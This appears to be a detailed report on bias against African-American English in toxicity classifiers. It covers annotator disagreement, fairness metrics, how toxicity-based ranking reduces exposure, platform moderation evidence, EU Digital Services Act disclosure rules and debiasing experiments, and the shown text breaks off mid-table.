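The objection has merit because the large comparisons of tweets in African-American English with other tweets lacked reliable toxicity labels, and most of them used the same dialect model, which can disproportionately select tweets that contain swearing.

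"Cant fuhgit you" and "I can't forget you" mean the same thing and neither is rude, so the higher score for the African-American English version is a mistake. Matched pairs like this show that some of the gap is error, but there are too few of them to establish how much.

Classifiers tested on HateCheck made few mistakes on harmless swearing but many on reclaimed slurs, which is another reason to doubt that rudeness explains the whole difference in scores. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contain plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs. If so, the mistakes come from a gap in the data and affect the communities that use those slurs. The comparison is limited because HateCheck tests for hate speech, which swearing alone isn't, whereas a toxicity classifier is supposed to react to crude language.

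In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) measured the toxicity of tweets by prominent American drag queens. According to Sabadin and colleagues, a significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Dias Oliva and colleagues draw on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that some LGBTQ people exchange and that help them cope with hostility from others.

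The comparison alone doesn't give an error rate, because the drag queens did use rude words and a white nationalist can argue for expelling minorities without using any. But this also means that the score can rate an affectionate insult as more toxic than a polite call for persecution. A site that wants to protect people from hostility would be wrong to rank comments this way, even if the score accurately predicted strangers' reactions.

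### Whose judgement counts as correct?

Every error rate depends on how people labeled the comments. Jigsaw defines toxicity partly by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion, but doesn't specify which people. A stranger might leave when two friends trade insults, while the friends stay. Someone who hears the same racist remark every week may also stay, without finding it any less offensive.

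One answer is to ask the people whom the speech concerns, but this would not simply lead to fewer flags. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. LGBTQ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, LGBTQ raters were also slightly more likely than the control group to call comments toxic. People who are often attacked may be more tolerant of their own community's language and less tolerant of language aimed at them.

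Members of the same community also disagree with one another. In the study by Chance and colleagues, agreement among annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, never exceeded 0.33 on any question for any of the three slurs. The Wikipedia crowdworkers reached 0.45 on the same measure. When the annotators in the Chance study decided whether to report an n-word post by a Black author, their agreement was 0.17.

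Some of this disagreement came from different readings of the text. One post joked that women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released the album *Lemonade* in 2016, and another found it meaningless. In interviews, annotators connected their views to where they grew up and when they had first heard a word. A trans person said they did not reclaim the anti-gay slur because they saw it as belonging more to gay men.

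Alpha can exaggerate disagreement when nearly everyone gives the same answer. For n-word posts by outsiders, alpha was −0.06, slightly worse than chance, perhaps partly because most annotators wanted most of those posts reported. Still, the results are a problem for any plan to fix a classifier by hiring a few annotators from each community and treating their majority view as the truth.

Disagreement among annotators doesn't justify the outside reader's standard, however. Annotators could disagree about individual posts and still, as a group, be much more willing to leave up the n-word when a Black person wrote it. A classifier that ignores the writer's race leaves out a fact that changed many annotators' answers, rather than representing one side of the community's argument.

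How much of the gap is error therefore depends on the kind of post. Higher scores for harmless spelling or grammar are mistakes under any of these standards. Swearing among friends may be acceptable in some forums and against the rules in others. Whether a reclaimed slur is acceptable depends on the speaker and the audience, and members of the same community would disagree about some posts.

### How researchers measure the error

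Once researchers have chosen labels, they must decide how to compare groups. The simplest measure is each group's false positive rate, the chance that a non-toxic comment is flagged. But this rate depends on the threshold a site sets for flagging, so two sites using the same scores can get different rates.

A measure called AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect ranking gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. Borkan and colleagues calculate it in three ways for each group, using the rest of the comments as a "background":

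| Measure | Toxic comments come from | Acceptable comments come from | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | The classifier confuses toxic and acceptable comments within the group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | The background | The group | The group's acceptable comments score too high, so false positives are likely |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | The group | The background | The group's toxic comments score too low, so the classifier is likely to miss them |

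An invented example shows why subgroup AUC isn't enough. Suppose acceptable comments score 0.6 in AAE and 0.1 in SAE, and toxic ones score 0.9 in AAE and 0.4 in SAE. Within each dialect, every toxic comment outscores every acceptable one, so the subgroup AUC is a perfect 1. But a site that sets its threshold at 0.3 to catch the toxic SAE comments will also flag every acceptable AAE comment. Because every acceptable AAE comment outscores every toxic SAE one, the BPSN AUC for AAE is 0, the worst possible value.

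The same thing happened in milder form with the first version of Perspective's toxicity model. On template sentences containing "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98, but its BPSN AUC was 0.43, worse than guessing. By the sixth version, the BPSN AUC had risen from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

These results cover only part of the problem, because Jigsaw's slides on bias define a subgroup by the identities mentioned in a text, not by the author's identity. A classifier could get perfect results on the template sentences, which are all in SAE, and still give high scores to ordinary AAE. Researchers could apply the same measures to dialect, but they would need comments with known dialects and trustworthy toxicity labels. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reliable labels.

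Dixon and colleagues point out that an unfairly high score doesn't always put a comment at a disadvantage. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear earlier than others.

### Why two fair-sounding rules conflict

Someone designing a fair classifier might want equal precision across groups, so that, for example, 80 percent of flagged comments are toxic whoever wrote them. They might also want equal false positive rates, so that acceptable comments are equally likely to be flagged in every group. When one group's comments are toxic more often than another's, a classifier that catches the same share of each group's toxic comments can't satisfy both conditions unless it has no false positives or catches no toxic comments.

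In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 comments from each of two groups, 100 comments from group A and 200 from group B are toxic. The classifier's precision and recall are both 0.8 for each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 100 | 200 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 80 | 160 |
| All comments flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 20 | 40 |
| All acceptable comments | 900 | 800 |
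| False positive rate | 2.2% | 5% |

The general formula follows from the same steps. Let *b* be the base rate, meaning the share of a group's comments that are toxic. Let *R* be recall and *P* precision, and let *N* be the number of comments. The classifier correctly flags *RbN* comments. These make up a share *P* of everything it flags, so it wrongly flags *RbN*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Dividing by the number of acceptable comments, (1 − *b*)*N*, gives

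false positive rate = *R* × (1 − *P*)/*P* × *b*/(1 − *b*).

If precision and recall are the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate always has the higher false positive rate. The designer could instead hold recall at 80 percent for both groups and lower group B's false positive rate to group A's 2.2 percent. Precision would then have to be 90 percent for group B, compared with 80 percent for group A, so a flag on a group A comment would be twice as likely to be wrong as a flag on a group B comment.

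Base rates differ in real data, at least by subject. In the 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues released, annotators labelled 8 percent as toxic overall, and 28 percent of those that mentioned homosexuality. At those base rates, a classifier with precision and recall of 0.8 in both cases would have false positive rates of about 1.7 and 7.9 percent. Many of the comments that mentioned homosexuality were presumably written by people who aren't gay, so the figures don't measure how gay people write.

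The formula means that unequal false positive rates don't prove that a classifier is less accurate on one group's comments. But base rates can explain a large gap only if they differ greatly. If 10 percent of one group's comments are toxic, a classifier with the same precision and recall for both groups would produce a fivefold gap in false positive rates only if about 36 percent of the other group's comments were toxic. Anyone who uses base rates to defend a gap that large should have to show that they differ by that much.

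The calculation also doesn't make the gap fair to the people affected. In the example, an acceptable comment by someone in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one by someone in group A, because of what other members of group B wrote. Whether a site should accept this in return for equal precision depends on who should bear the burden of mistakes, which can't be settled by calculation.

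The most serious difficulty is that base rates are calculated from annotators' labels. In the Davidson dataset, annotators labelled at least seven in eight AAE tweets as offensive or hateful, so different base rates could account for much of the gap in false positives that Sap and colleagues found there in 2019. But if the annotators misjudged AAE, the base rate for AAE tweets is wrong too.

Suppose that groups A and B each post 100 toxic comments in every 1,000, but annotators also mislabel 100 of group B's acceptable comments as toxic. Group B then appears to have a base rate of 20 percent. A classifier with precision and recall of 0.8 against those labels flags 160 of the 200 comments labelled toxic and 40 others. If it flags the mislabelled comments as often as the truly toxic ones, 80 of the 160 are acceptable, so it wrongly flags 120 of group B's 900 acceptable comments. Measured against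 the labels, group B's false positive rate would be 5 percent, which the formula seems to explain, but the true rate would be 13 percent.

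## How does a higher score change who gets seen?

A difference in scores can change which comments people read even when it barely affects which ones a site removes. A filter acts only on comments above its threshold, but a sort uses the score to order all of them, so the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 matters even though hardly any site would remove either comment.

### A hundred equally good comments

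An invented example shows how much sorting can magnify a gap. An article has 100 comments, all harmless and equally good, and 20 of them are in AAE. The classifier gives the AAE comments an average score of 0.3 and the others 0.2. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1.

If the site removes every comment that scores above 0.5, it removes few comments from either group. The threshold is two standard deviations above the average score for AAE comments and three above the average for the others, so the filter removes about 2.3 percent of the AAE comments and 0.1 percent of the rest. The filter is about 17 times as likely to remove an AAE comment, but it removes only roughly one for every two articles, which few readers would notice.

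Now suppose the site keeps all 100 comments and shows the lowest scores first. A comment needs a score below about 0.08 to reach the top ten. That is 2.2 standard deviations below the average for AAE comments, but only 1.2 below the average for other comments. AAE comments make up 20 percent of the discussion but get about 3 percent of the top ten places. On about three in four articles, the top ten would contain no AAE comments.

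Few sites would rank comments by toxicity alone. Suppose a site ranks them by quality minus toxicity, and quality has the same average in both groups and a standard deviation of 0.2. Quality then affects the order more than toxicity does, because it varies twice as much. The combined score has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22, so the gap of 0.1 between the groups is a little under half a standard deviation. AAE comments still get only about 10 percent of the top places.

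| Order of the comments | Chance that an AAE comment reaches the top ten | Chance for any other comment | AAE share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Lowest toxicity first | 1.5% | 12% | 3% |
| Quality minus toxicity | 5% | 11% | 10% |

The effect depends on how the site uses the score. If the site only pushes down comments that score above 0.5 and otherwise ignores the score, the effect is about as small as the filter's.

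When Ghimire plotted toxic-bert's scores, most SAE tweets were very close to 0, while AAE tweets were more spread out. A filter with any normal threshold treats scores of 0.01 and 0.05 alike, but sorting by score puts one comment above the other. Resende and colleagues found that the toxicity models' bias in YouTube film reviews was less apparent at a cut-off of 0.55. A site that filtered at 0.55 would therefore show less of the bias than one that sorted by the same scores. In their Twitter data, tweets with AAE expressions scored higher throughout the range, so the bias would affect both kinds of site.

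### From position to exposure

Ranking a comment eleventh instead of tenth matters only if people stop reading around there. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018), Singh and Joachims account for this by starting from position bias, the share of people viewing a ranking who look at a given position. Researchers can measure position bias with eye-tracking or estimate it by swapping items between positions, according to *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019).

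A comment's exposure is the position bias of the place it occupies. If the order changes from one visitor to the next, its exposure is an average over the places it might occupy:

exposure of comment *i* = Σ *P*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that comment *i* appears at position *j*, and *v*ⱼ is the position bias at *j*. A group's exposure is the average exposure of its members.

Singh and Joachims illustrate this with six job applicants whom a website ranks for employers. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77 percent of employers would find the applicant relevant. The men take the first three places, although their average score is only 0.03 higher. Singh and Joachims say the women get 30 percent less exposure under a common formula for position bias, 1/log(1 + *j*), where *j* is the applicant's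 place in the ranking. With base-2 logarithms, the formula gives average exposures of 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women, which is 45 percent less. The 30 percent seems to be the difference between the two averages.

If the invented discussion is sorted from least to most toxic and people read all of it, the same formula gives the average AAE comment about 23 percent less exposure than the average other comment. If nobody reads past the tenth comment, the gap is nearly 90 percent. The harm from the same scores can therefore be modest or severe, depending on how far people scroll.

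A site also has to decide what counts as a fair division of exposure. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), a survey of the field, describes two possible rules. One gives each group the same average exposure per item, and the other gives each group exposure in proportion to how useful its items are. When all 100 comments are equally useful, both rules give AAE writers a fifth of the total exposure. On a real site the rules can conflict, and the second requires a trustworthy measure of usefulness.

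Singh and Joachims take relevance scores as given. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the men's small advantage could come from 3 percent of employers being biased against women, but say they aren't addressing that problem. Toxicity scores raise the same problem. If a site treats a low toxicity score as a sign of quality, it can divide exposure in exact proportion to "quality" and still give AAE writers less than they deserve.

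### How a low place costs votes

A comment that few people see also gets few votes, and many sites use votes to decide what to show next. For *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger recorded the activity of 309 Reddit users for a year through a browser extension. Participants were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. The formula that Singh and Joachims use predicts a ratio of about 3.5, so it approximates the first ten places reasonably well. Interest dropped sharply after the 25th post, where Reddit's page ended by default.

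Participants voted on 41,540 posts, 73 percent of the time without first opening the post or its comments. News readers may behave differently, because the participants were volunteers and the study tracked the position of posts, not comments.

Reddit usually puts popular posts near the top, which makes it hard to tell whether people click on them because of their position or because they are better. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) used a statistical model to separate the two effects. It estimated that views fell exponentially down the list on both Reddit and Hacker News, a technology news site, with a further drop on Hacker News after position 30, where the first page ended.

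The Guardian is a useful comparison because it showed comments in chronological order, so votes can't have determined their position. *Top Comment or Flop Comment?* (2020) found that a comment's average number of upvotes and replies varied with its place in the thread. But people who comment early may differ from those who comment late, so position may not explain the whole pattern.

The best evidence that early votes matter comes from a randomised experiment by Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on a site similar to Reddit. A positive rating from the researchers made people 32 percent more likely to rate the comment positively and raised its final rating by 25 percent on average, according to the abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Social influence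 bias*. When the researchers gave a comment a negative rating, people tended to correct it.

That correction probably wouldn't help a comment that a toxicity score had pushed down the page. Readers can see an undeserved negative rating and respond to it, but they can't see the votes a comment would have received if it had ranked higher.

Suppose 1,000 people open a discussion. The formula for position bias predicts that all of them will see the first comment and 29 percent will see the tenth. If one in 50 people who see a comment recommends it, the first gets 20 recommendations and the tenth about six, even if they are equally good. A site that later sorted by recommendations would keep them in the same order, even if it had stopped using toxicity scores.

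An early setback hurts a comment more in a long discussion. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) notes that Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, so a single downvote could hide a comment in a large thread.

### What people say platforms removed

Platforms know which posts they removed or demoted, but outsiders usually have to ask the people affected. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, surveyed 909 American adults, oversampling racial and sexual minorities and conservatives. They asked respondents whether a platform had taken down any of their content or their account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

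Overall, 29 percent of participants reported losing content and 12 percent reported losing an account. Among transgender participants, 46 percent reported losing content, compared with 26 percent of cisgender participants, and 19 percent reported losing an account, compared with 10 percent. Conservatives also reported more of both kinds of loss than political moderates did.

Sixteen percent of Black participants reported losing an account, compared with 10 percent of white participants, and the difference was significant after adjusting for age, income, politics and other characteristics. Black participants' adjusted odds of losing content were about 1.4 times those of white participants, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The abstract's claim that all three groups lost both content and accounts more often therefore overstates the evidence about Black users'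 content.

In a second survey, the researchers asked 207 Black, transgender or conservative people about posts that platforms had removed. Eleven of the 100 Black participants described removed posts about racism or racial justice, compared with two of the other 107. Transgender participants often described posts that a platform had wrongly treated as adult content. Conservatives more often described posts that the researchers judged to be false, offensive or against the rules. One conservative had called someone an idiot on Quora, which deleted the post for violating its civility guidelines.

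The researchers couldn't check these reports against a platform's records. They also asked only about removals that people disagreed with, so a group that more often disputes fair decisions would appear to suffer more unfair ones. The researchers, who describe themselves as politically liberal, mostly had to rely on an author's description of a post to judge whether it broke the rules. The study is fairly good evidence that Black users report losing accounts more often, and weaker evidence that platforms treat them unfairly. It cannot show how often a classifier was responsible, and the researchers did not ask about demotion.

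Haimson and colleagues also cite press reports about an internal study at Facebook, which owns Instagram. In 2019, the company's researchers found that a proposed moderation system for Instagram was 50 percent more likely to automatically disable Black users' accounts than white users'. Their superiors stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. The researchers could study actual accounts rather than rely on people's memories, but the company did not publish the analysis. The finding also concerns disabling accounts, a far harsher penalty than a lower place in a feed.

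### Do people report Black users more often?

Platforms also rely on reports from users, who could be biased against certain people whatever those people write. Feezell, Conroy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Who Gets Flagged?* with 2,500 members of a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits to represent the US population. In July 2021, each participant saw four short imitation Twitter feeds and marked any posts they would report for violating community standards.

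Every feed contained two ordinary posts and one that was inflammatory but did not break the usual rules. One inflammatory post called all police officers racist and said "we should burn it all down". Another said the country would be better off if members of Antifa were dead. The researchers varied the poster's name and photograph so that the same words seemed to come from a Black man, a Black woman, a white man, a white woman or an unidentified person.

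The poster's apparent race and gender made no significant difference, and people were not more lenient towards posters of their own race. Democrats reported all four posts more often than Republicans did.

This may be compatible with the finding by Lee and colleagues that users disproportionately flag disclosures of racism. Feezell and colleagues kept the words the same and changed the person speaking, while Lee and colleagues compared posts about different subjects. None of the four inflammatory posts described being a target of racism, and none was written in AAE. People could treat speakers even-handedly and still object to accounts of racism, which Black users are more likely to write.

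A null result doesn't rule out a small bias, and people may be more careful when a survey asks them to apply a platform's rules than when a neighbour's post annoys them. The experiment is still stronger evidence on its narrow question than any collection of personal accounts, because the name beside each post was chosen at random.

### Nextdoor and TikTok users' accounts

During the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, several Nextdoor users told reporters that moderators had deleted their posts about race. BuzzFeed News' *Nextdoor Says It Supports Black Lives Matter* describes a post in which Viviene Huston, a 21-year-old restaurant worker in Atlanta, asked her neighbours to learn why people were protesting. The post disappeared within an hour. A moderator told her that it concerned national politics, that it asked for donations and that it used Nextdoor as a soapbox.

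In Oakland, Nextdoor suspended Deleana Seymour for 48 hours after she criticised "racists on Nextdoor". Moderators had flagged her comment under a rule about keeping conversations "civil and respectful". Seymour, who had been a moderator in another neighbourhood, said members often report people of colour who object to racism.

Huston's case is well documented because BuzzFeed News saw her correspondence with the moderator and Nextdoor later restored the post. Dozens of people then thanked her or asked how they could help. But volunteers decided to remove these posts, so the cases are not evidence about a toxicity classifier. There are also too few cases to tell whether moderators removed posts about racism more often than other political posts.

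Demotion is harder to document because the post stays up. People call it shadowbanning when a platform reduces the reach of someone's posts without telling them. Williams (2023), in *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok*, examined videos by 11 Black creators, ten women and one non-binary person. Several complained that they had suddenly lost viewers. They tended to call it a "glitch" instead of accusing TikTok of discrimination, and they advised one another on how to recover. One said that she had spent a month working out what the algorithm favored, and then it changed.

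The study can't establish that TikTok suppressed Black creators. Williams searched for videos partly by the tag #TikTokGlitch, which people would use if they believed something had gone wrong. All 11 creators had large followings, and the study included no white creators, who might have had similar losses. Changing tastes or a new algorithm that affected everyone could also explain a drop in views.

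Some users try to rule out such explanations by testing one another's posts. University of Michigan researchers who studied people who suspected shadowbanning called this "collaborative algorithm investigation", according to University of Michigan News' *Shadowbanning*. For example, one user might search for another's posts. This can reveal that a post is missing from the results, but it can't easily show that a feed displayed the post to half as many people as it otherwise would have, or why.

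Major platforms deny shadowbanning or say the word doesn't describe what they do. Users can't see the platforms' records, so they develop what Mayworm and colleagues call folk theories, explanations for decisions that seem unclear or contradictory. A folk theory may be right, but someone who has heard that TikTok suppresses posts about racism will probably blame suppression when one does badly, and is less likely to look for a cause when a post about cooking does badly.

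### Facebook's race-blind rules

The best evidence from inside a large platform concerns Facebook, whose hate speech rules for years treated attacks on all racial groups alike. Its software therefore applied the same standard to contempt for white people as to contempt for Black people. In December 2020, The Washington Post's *Facebook is overhauling its hate speech algorithms* reported that these policies had led Facebook to delete innocuous posts by people of colour, while it was more vigilant about slurs against white users.

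A longer Washington Post story from November 2021, carried by the Press Herald, describes the documents behind the overhaul. In 2019, Facebook researchers showed more than 10,000 users examples from a set of 75 hateful posts and asked which were the most harmful. Of the ten that users judged worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. White conservatives the researchers visited in Southern states largely agreed with these judgements.

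According to a document from April 2020, about 90 percent of the hate speech subject to removal expressed contempt, disgust or claims of inferiority about white people and men, though the period this covers is unclear. Statements such as "men are pigs" were more common than the worst racist attacks, and Facebook's software was better at finding them. Facebook had also stopped the software from deleting many slurs automatically, because it couldn't reliably recognise when members of a community were using them in a friendly way. This protected some reclaimed language but left up some of the worst abuse.

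The researchers proposed limiting automatic removal to hate speech against five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. Facebook would still have deleted direct threats against anyone. In February 2020, executives rejected most of the plan, partly because it left out groups such as women and Mexicans. But they agreed to stop automatically removing contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. A Facebook spokesman said the full plan would have meant fewer automated removals of hate speech, including claims that women are inferior.

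These documents are strong evidence that applying the same rules to every group can produce lopsided results. They are weaker evidence about people who describe racism, because the figures count the targets of posts and not the people who wrote them. The 90 percent could include complaints about racist treatment by white people as well as ordinary insults. Black users had said for years that Facebook blocked them for writing about racism, but company representatives dismissed their complaints as anecdotal. The published figures don't show how often Facebook blocked people for that reason.

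The software also screened for hate speech rather than toxicity, and the documents describe deletion rather than ranking. But a toxicity classifier can make a similar mistake when a disclosure names the offender's race.

### No audit of exposure by dialect

No published audit appears to have measured how a toxicity ranker changes exposure by dialect. The closest studies, including Ghimire's from 2025, measure scores or count how many posts would exceed a threshold. The field studies mostly count removals or ask people what they think happened.

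This gap is easy to miss because writers often discuss removal and demotion together. DSA Observatory's *Disparate Content Moderation* (2023), a report on how European civil society groups approach the issue, covers downranking, shadowbanning, blocking and removal under one heading. The evidence it cites on harm to Black people, including the survey by Haimson and colleagues, is about excessive removal.

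An audit would need to compare how the same comments rank with and without the toxicity score. The platform could calculate the ranking without the score and keep it hidden from users. To convert the change in ranking into a change in exposure, researchers would need to know how likely readers are to see a comment at each position. They would also need a reliable way to identify AAE. Word-based dialect models would be a poor choice because they tend to pick out comments with swearing. Asking consenting commenters how they speak would be slower but more trustworthy.

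Comparing the order of comments with and without the score would miss the recommendations a comment loses because it was first placed low on the page. To measure that loss, a site would have to randomly assign discussions to be sorted with or without the score, then count the views, replies and recommendations that AAE comments received. A news site could run this test on its own, since it controls the page and already records recommendations.

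Until someone measures the effect on a real site, its size is unknown. The invented example shows only that it could be large. The exposure of AAE comments would hardly change if a site gave toxicity little weight, or if those comments scored about the same as others on its articles.

### What European law makes platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to tell people about some demotions. Under Article 17, a service that restricts a post because the post is illegal or violates the service's terms must send the author a statement of reasons, and the Act explicitly counts demotion as a restriction. The statement must identify the restriction, the facts behind it and the rule or law the post violated. It must also disclose any use of automated tools and explain how the author can challenge the decision.

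Horten (2024), in *Shadow bans*, reports that a Dutch court confirmed that the DSA covers shadowbanning when a platform uses it to moderate content. Britain's Online Safety Act lacks the DSA's procedural safeguards, so British users may have no similar remedy.

Demotion is hard to define because every ranking puts some posts below others, so one could argue that a post has no normal position to be demoted from. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, argues that the law can define demotion as a change a platform makes after calculating a post's relevance from engagement. If a post scores 60 for relevance and the platform cuts that to 30 because the text seems toxic, the platform has demoted it.

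Under that definition, a platform could avoid the duty to notify authors by including toxicity in the formula from the start, as the site in the invented example does by ranking comments on quality minus toxicity. The AAE writer loses just as much exposure, but the site applies no separate penalty. Leerssen acknowledges that regulating demotion this way leaves out much of a platform's power over ranking, including its choice of what to promote.

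It is also unclear how Article 17 applies to posts that are rude but allowed. If a platform states in its terms that it shows toxic posts to fewer people, a demoted author would have a good argument for receiving a statement of reasons. If the terms don't mention toxicity, the platform could argue that it was ranking posts, not enforcing a rule.

Article 27 separately requires online platforms to state in their terms the main factors their recommendation systems use and why those factors matter. A user might learn from this that toxicity affects ranking, but not what score a particular post received. Article 27 probably doesn't apply to most news sites, because the Act's introduction gives a newspaper's comment section as an example of a minor feature that need not make the publisher an online platform.

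None of these disclosures would reveal a difference between dialects, since each statement concerns one post and doesn't record the dialect of the post's author. Article 40 may be more useful because it lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, including discrimination. Most people who write in AAE live in the United States, so researchers using Article 40 would have to show that the ranking creates a risk for people in the EU.

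## Can the bias be reduced?

Researchers have reduced the bias but so far have not removed it. By changing the training labels or the training method, they have made classifiers wrongly flag roughly 15 to 25 percent fewer acceptable AAE tweets, usually with little loss of overall accuracy. The main experiments date from 2020 and 2021 and rely heavily on one dataset. Much of the newer work concerns comments that mention an identity, which is a different problem from dialect. Most publishers can't retrain the classifier they use, but they can decide how to use its scores and test it before launch.

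### Correcting the labels

A classifier trained on labels biased against AAE will learn that bias, so the most direct remedy is to correct the labels. Annotators rate fewer AAE tweets as offensive when they are told the writer's likely dialect or race, but paying people to relabel a whole dataset is expensive. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried relabeling the Founta dataset automatically. They gave the language model GPT-3 four example pairs and had it rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless.

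The relabelling changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets. A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7 percent of acceptable AAE tweets, down from 16.8 percent. F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6, though some of that loss may not be real, because the test labels have the same bias as the old training labels. The researchers also tested the classifier on tweets by people who had reported their race. With the old labels, it flagged 12.6 percent of African American users' tweets and 7.2 percent of white users' tweets. With the new labels, the figures were 10.6 and 6.9 percent, so about two-thirds of the gap between the groups remained.

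Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84 percent of them. They still warn against using the method on a real site, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE. GPT-3 also removed more than dialect. In one tweet it changed "yo ass" to "you", a fair translation, but in others it replaced the n-word with "guy" and "fuck with" with "like". Whether those tweets should be labeled harmless depends on the forum.

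Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting AAE speakers as annotators instead. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, tested a related idea, recruiting annotators from the group a post is about. They collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, half from members of the group discussed and half from outsiders. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5 percent of the posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, including posts about Black people, but they underestimated the harm in posts about Asian people.

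The researchers then trained the same language model on each set of labels and tested it on 669 posts, counting the group members' judgement as correct. It got 75.2 percent right when trained on group members' labels, 72.3 percent when trained on outsiders' labels, and 74.9 percent, or about two posts fewer than with group members' labels, when trained on a majority vote of both. The untrained model got 64.3 percent, so most of the improvement came from having any human labels. The posts were about minorities but written by software, so the result is weak evidence about AAE.

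Having a language model do the labelling, with the author's dialect stated in its instructions, would be cheaper but could increase the bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* found that naming the dialect made models' judgements of AAE writers' character more biased. Naming the dialect had the opposite effect when people judged offensiveness. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, also warns that language models' judgements vary less than people's, a drawback when the purpose is to include views that a majority vote would discard.

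### Changing how the classifier learns

If nobody can correct the labels, developers can try to stop the classifier from learning their bias. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) tried this with adversarial training in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and a separate program, the adversary, uses them to predict whether it is in AAE.

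The researchers first trained the encoder and classifier in the ordinary way. They then alternated between two steps. In one, they trained the adversary to recognise AAE. In the other, they adjusted the encoder and classifier to minimise

α × (error in predicting abuse) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's output from 0.5).

An output of 0.5 means that the adversary is only guessing the dialect, so the second term rewards the encoder for leaving dialect out of the numbers it produces. The researchers set α to 0.05, which gave that term 95 percent of the weight.

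On the Founta dataset, the method lowered the share of acceptable AAE tweets wrongly labelled abusive from 20.9 to 17.7 percent, and accuracy fell from 81.2 to 80.3 percent. On the Davidson dataset, the share wrongly labelled offensive rose from 38.3 to 42.6 percent. Annotators had labelled 97 percent of the AAE tweets in that dataset as toxic, which left only 49 acceptable ones to test.

The encoder always retained some information about dialect. The adversary's accuracy in recognising AAE dropped by at most ten percentage points, and training beyond that point made the classifier much worse at detecting abuse. Words that mark a tweet as AAE and words that annotators consider abusive overlap too much to separate cleanly.

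Zhou and colleagues tested two other kinds of automated debiasing. One trains a simple model on the suspected bias alone, such as the dialect estimate, and then trains the main classifier to rely on other evidence. Using this method for dialect barely reduced false flags on AAE, from 16.8 to 16.1 percent. Using it for swear words reduced false flags on tweets that contained them from 65 to 44 percent, but overall F1 fell from 92 to 86.

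The other kind of method removes training examples that are too easy, on the theory that a swear word or dialect marker is enough to predict their label. The most successful version kept only the third of the tweets that were hardest for the classifier. False flags on tweets that a dialect model identified as AAE fell to 13.7 percent, with no loss of F1. But the gap between African American and white users' tweets stayed almost the same, at 5.3 percentage points compared with 5.4. Improvement on tweets selected by a dialect model may therefore not show that a method helps African American users.

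A classifier trained to ignore dialect also can't learn that a phrase like "his ass" is harmless in AAE. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) therefore did the reverse of adversarial training and taught a model to recognise AAE alongside offensiveness and several related qualities. This raised F1 in most cases.

*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) uses dialect more explicitly. A general classifier scores every tweet. If it flags one, Blodgett's dialect model estimates whether the tweet is in AAE, and if so, a second classifier makes the final decision. The researchers trained the second classifier first on a large collection of unlabelled AAE tweets and then on labelled ones. On the Founta dataset, false flags on AAE fell from 22.9 to 18.3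 percent, while the share of toxic AAE tweets that the system missed rose from 0.1 to 1.6 percent.

These four results all come from the Founta dataset, though the studies identified AAE and grouped the labels in different ways.

| Method | Acceptable AAE tweets flagged before | After | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Xia and colleagues) | 20.9% | 17.7% | Accuracy 81.2 to 80.3 |
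| Training on the hardest third (Zhou and colleagues) | 16.8% | 13.7% | F1 92.3 to 92.6 |
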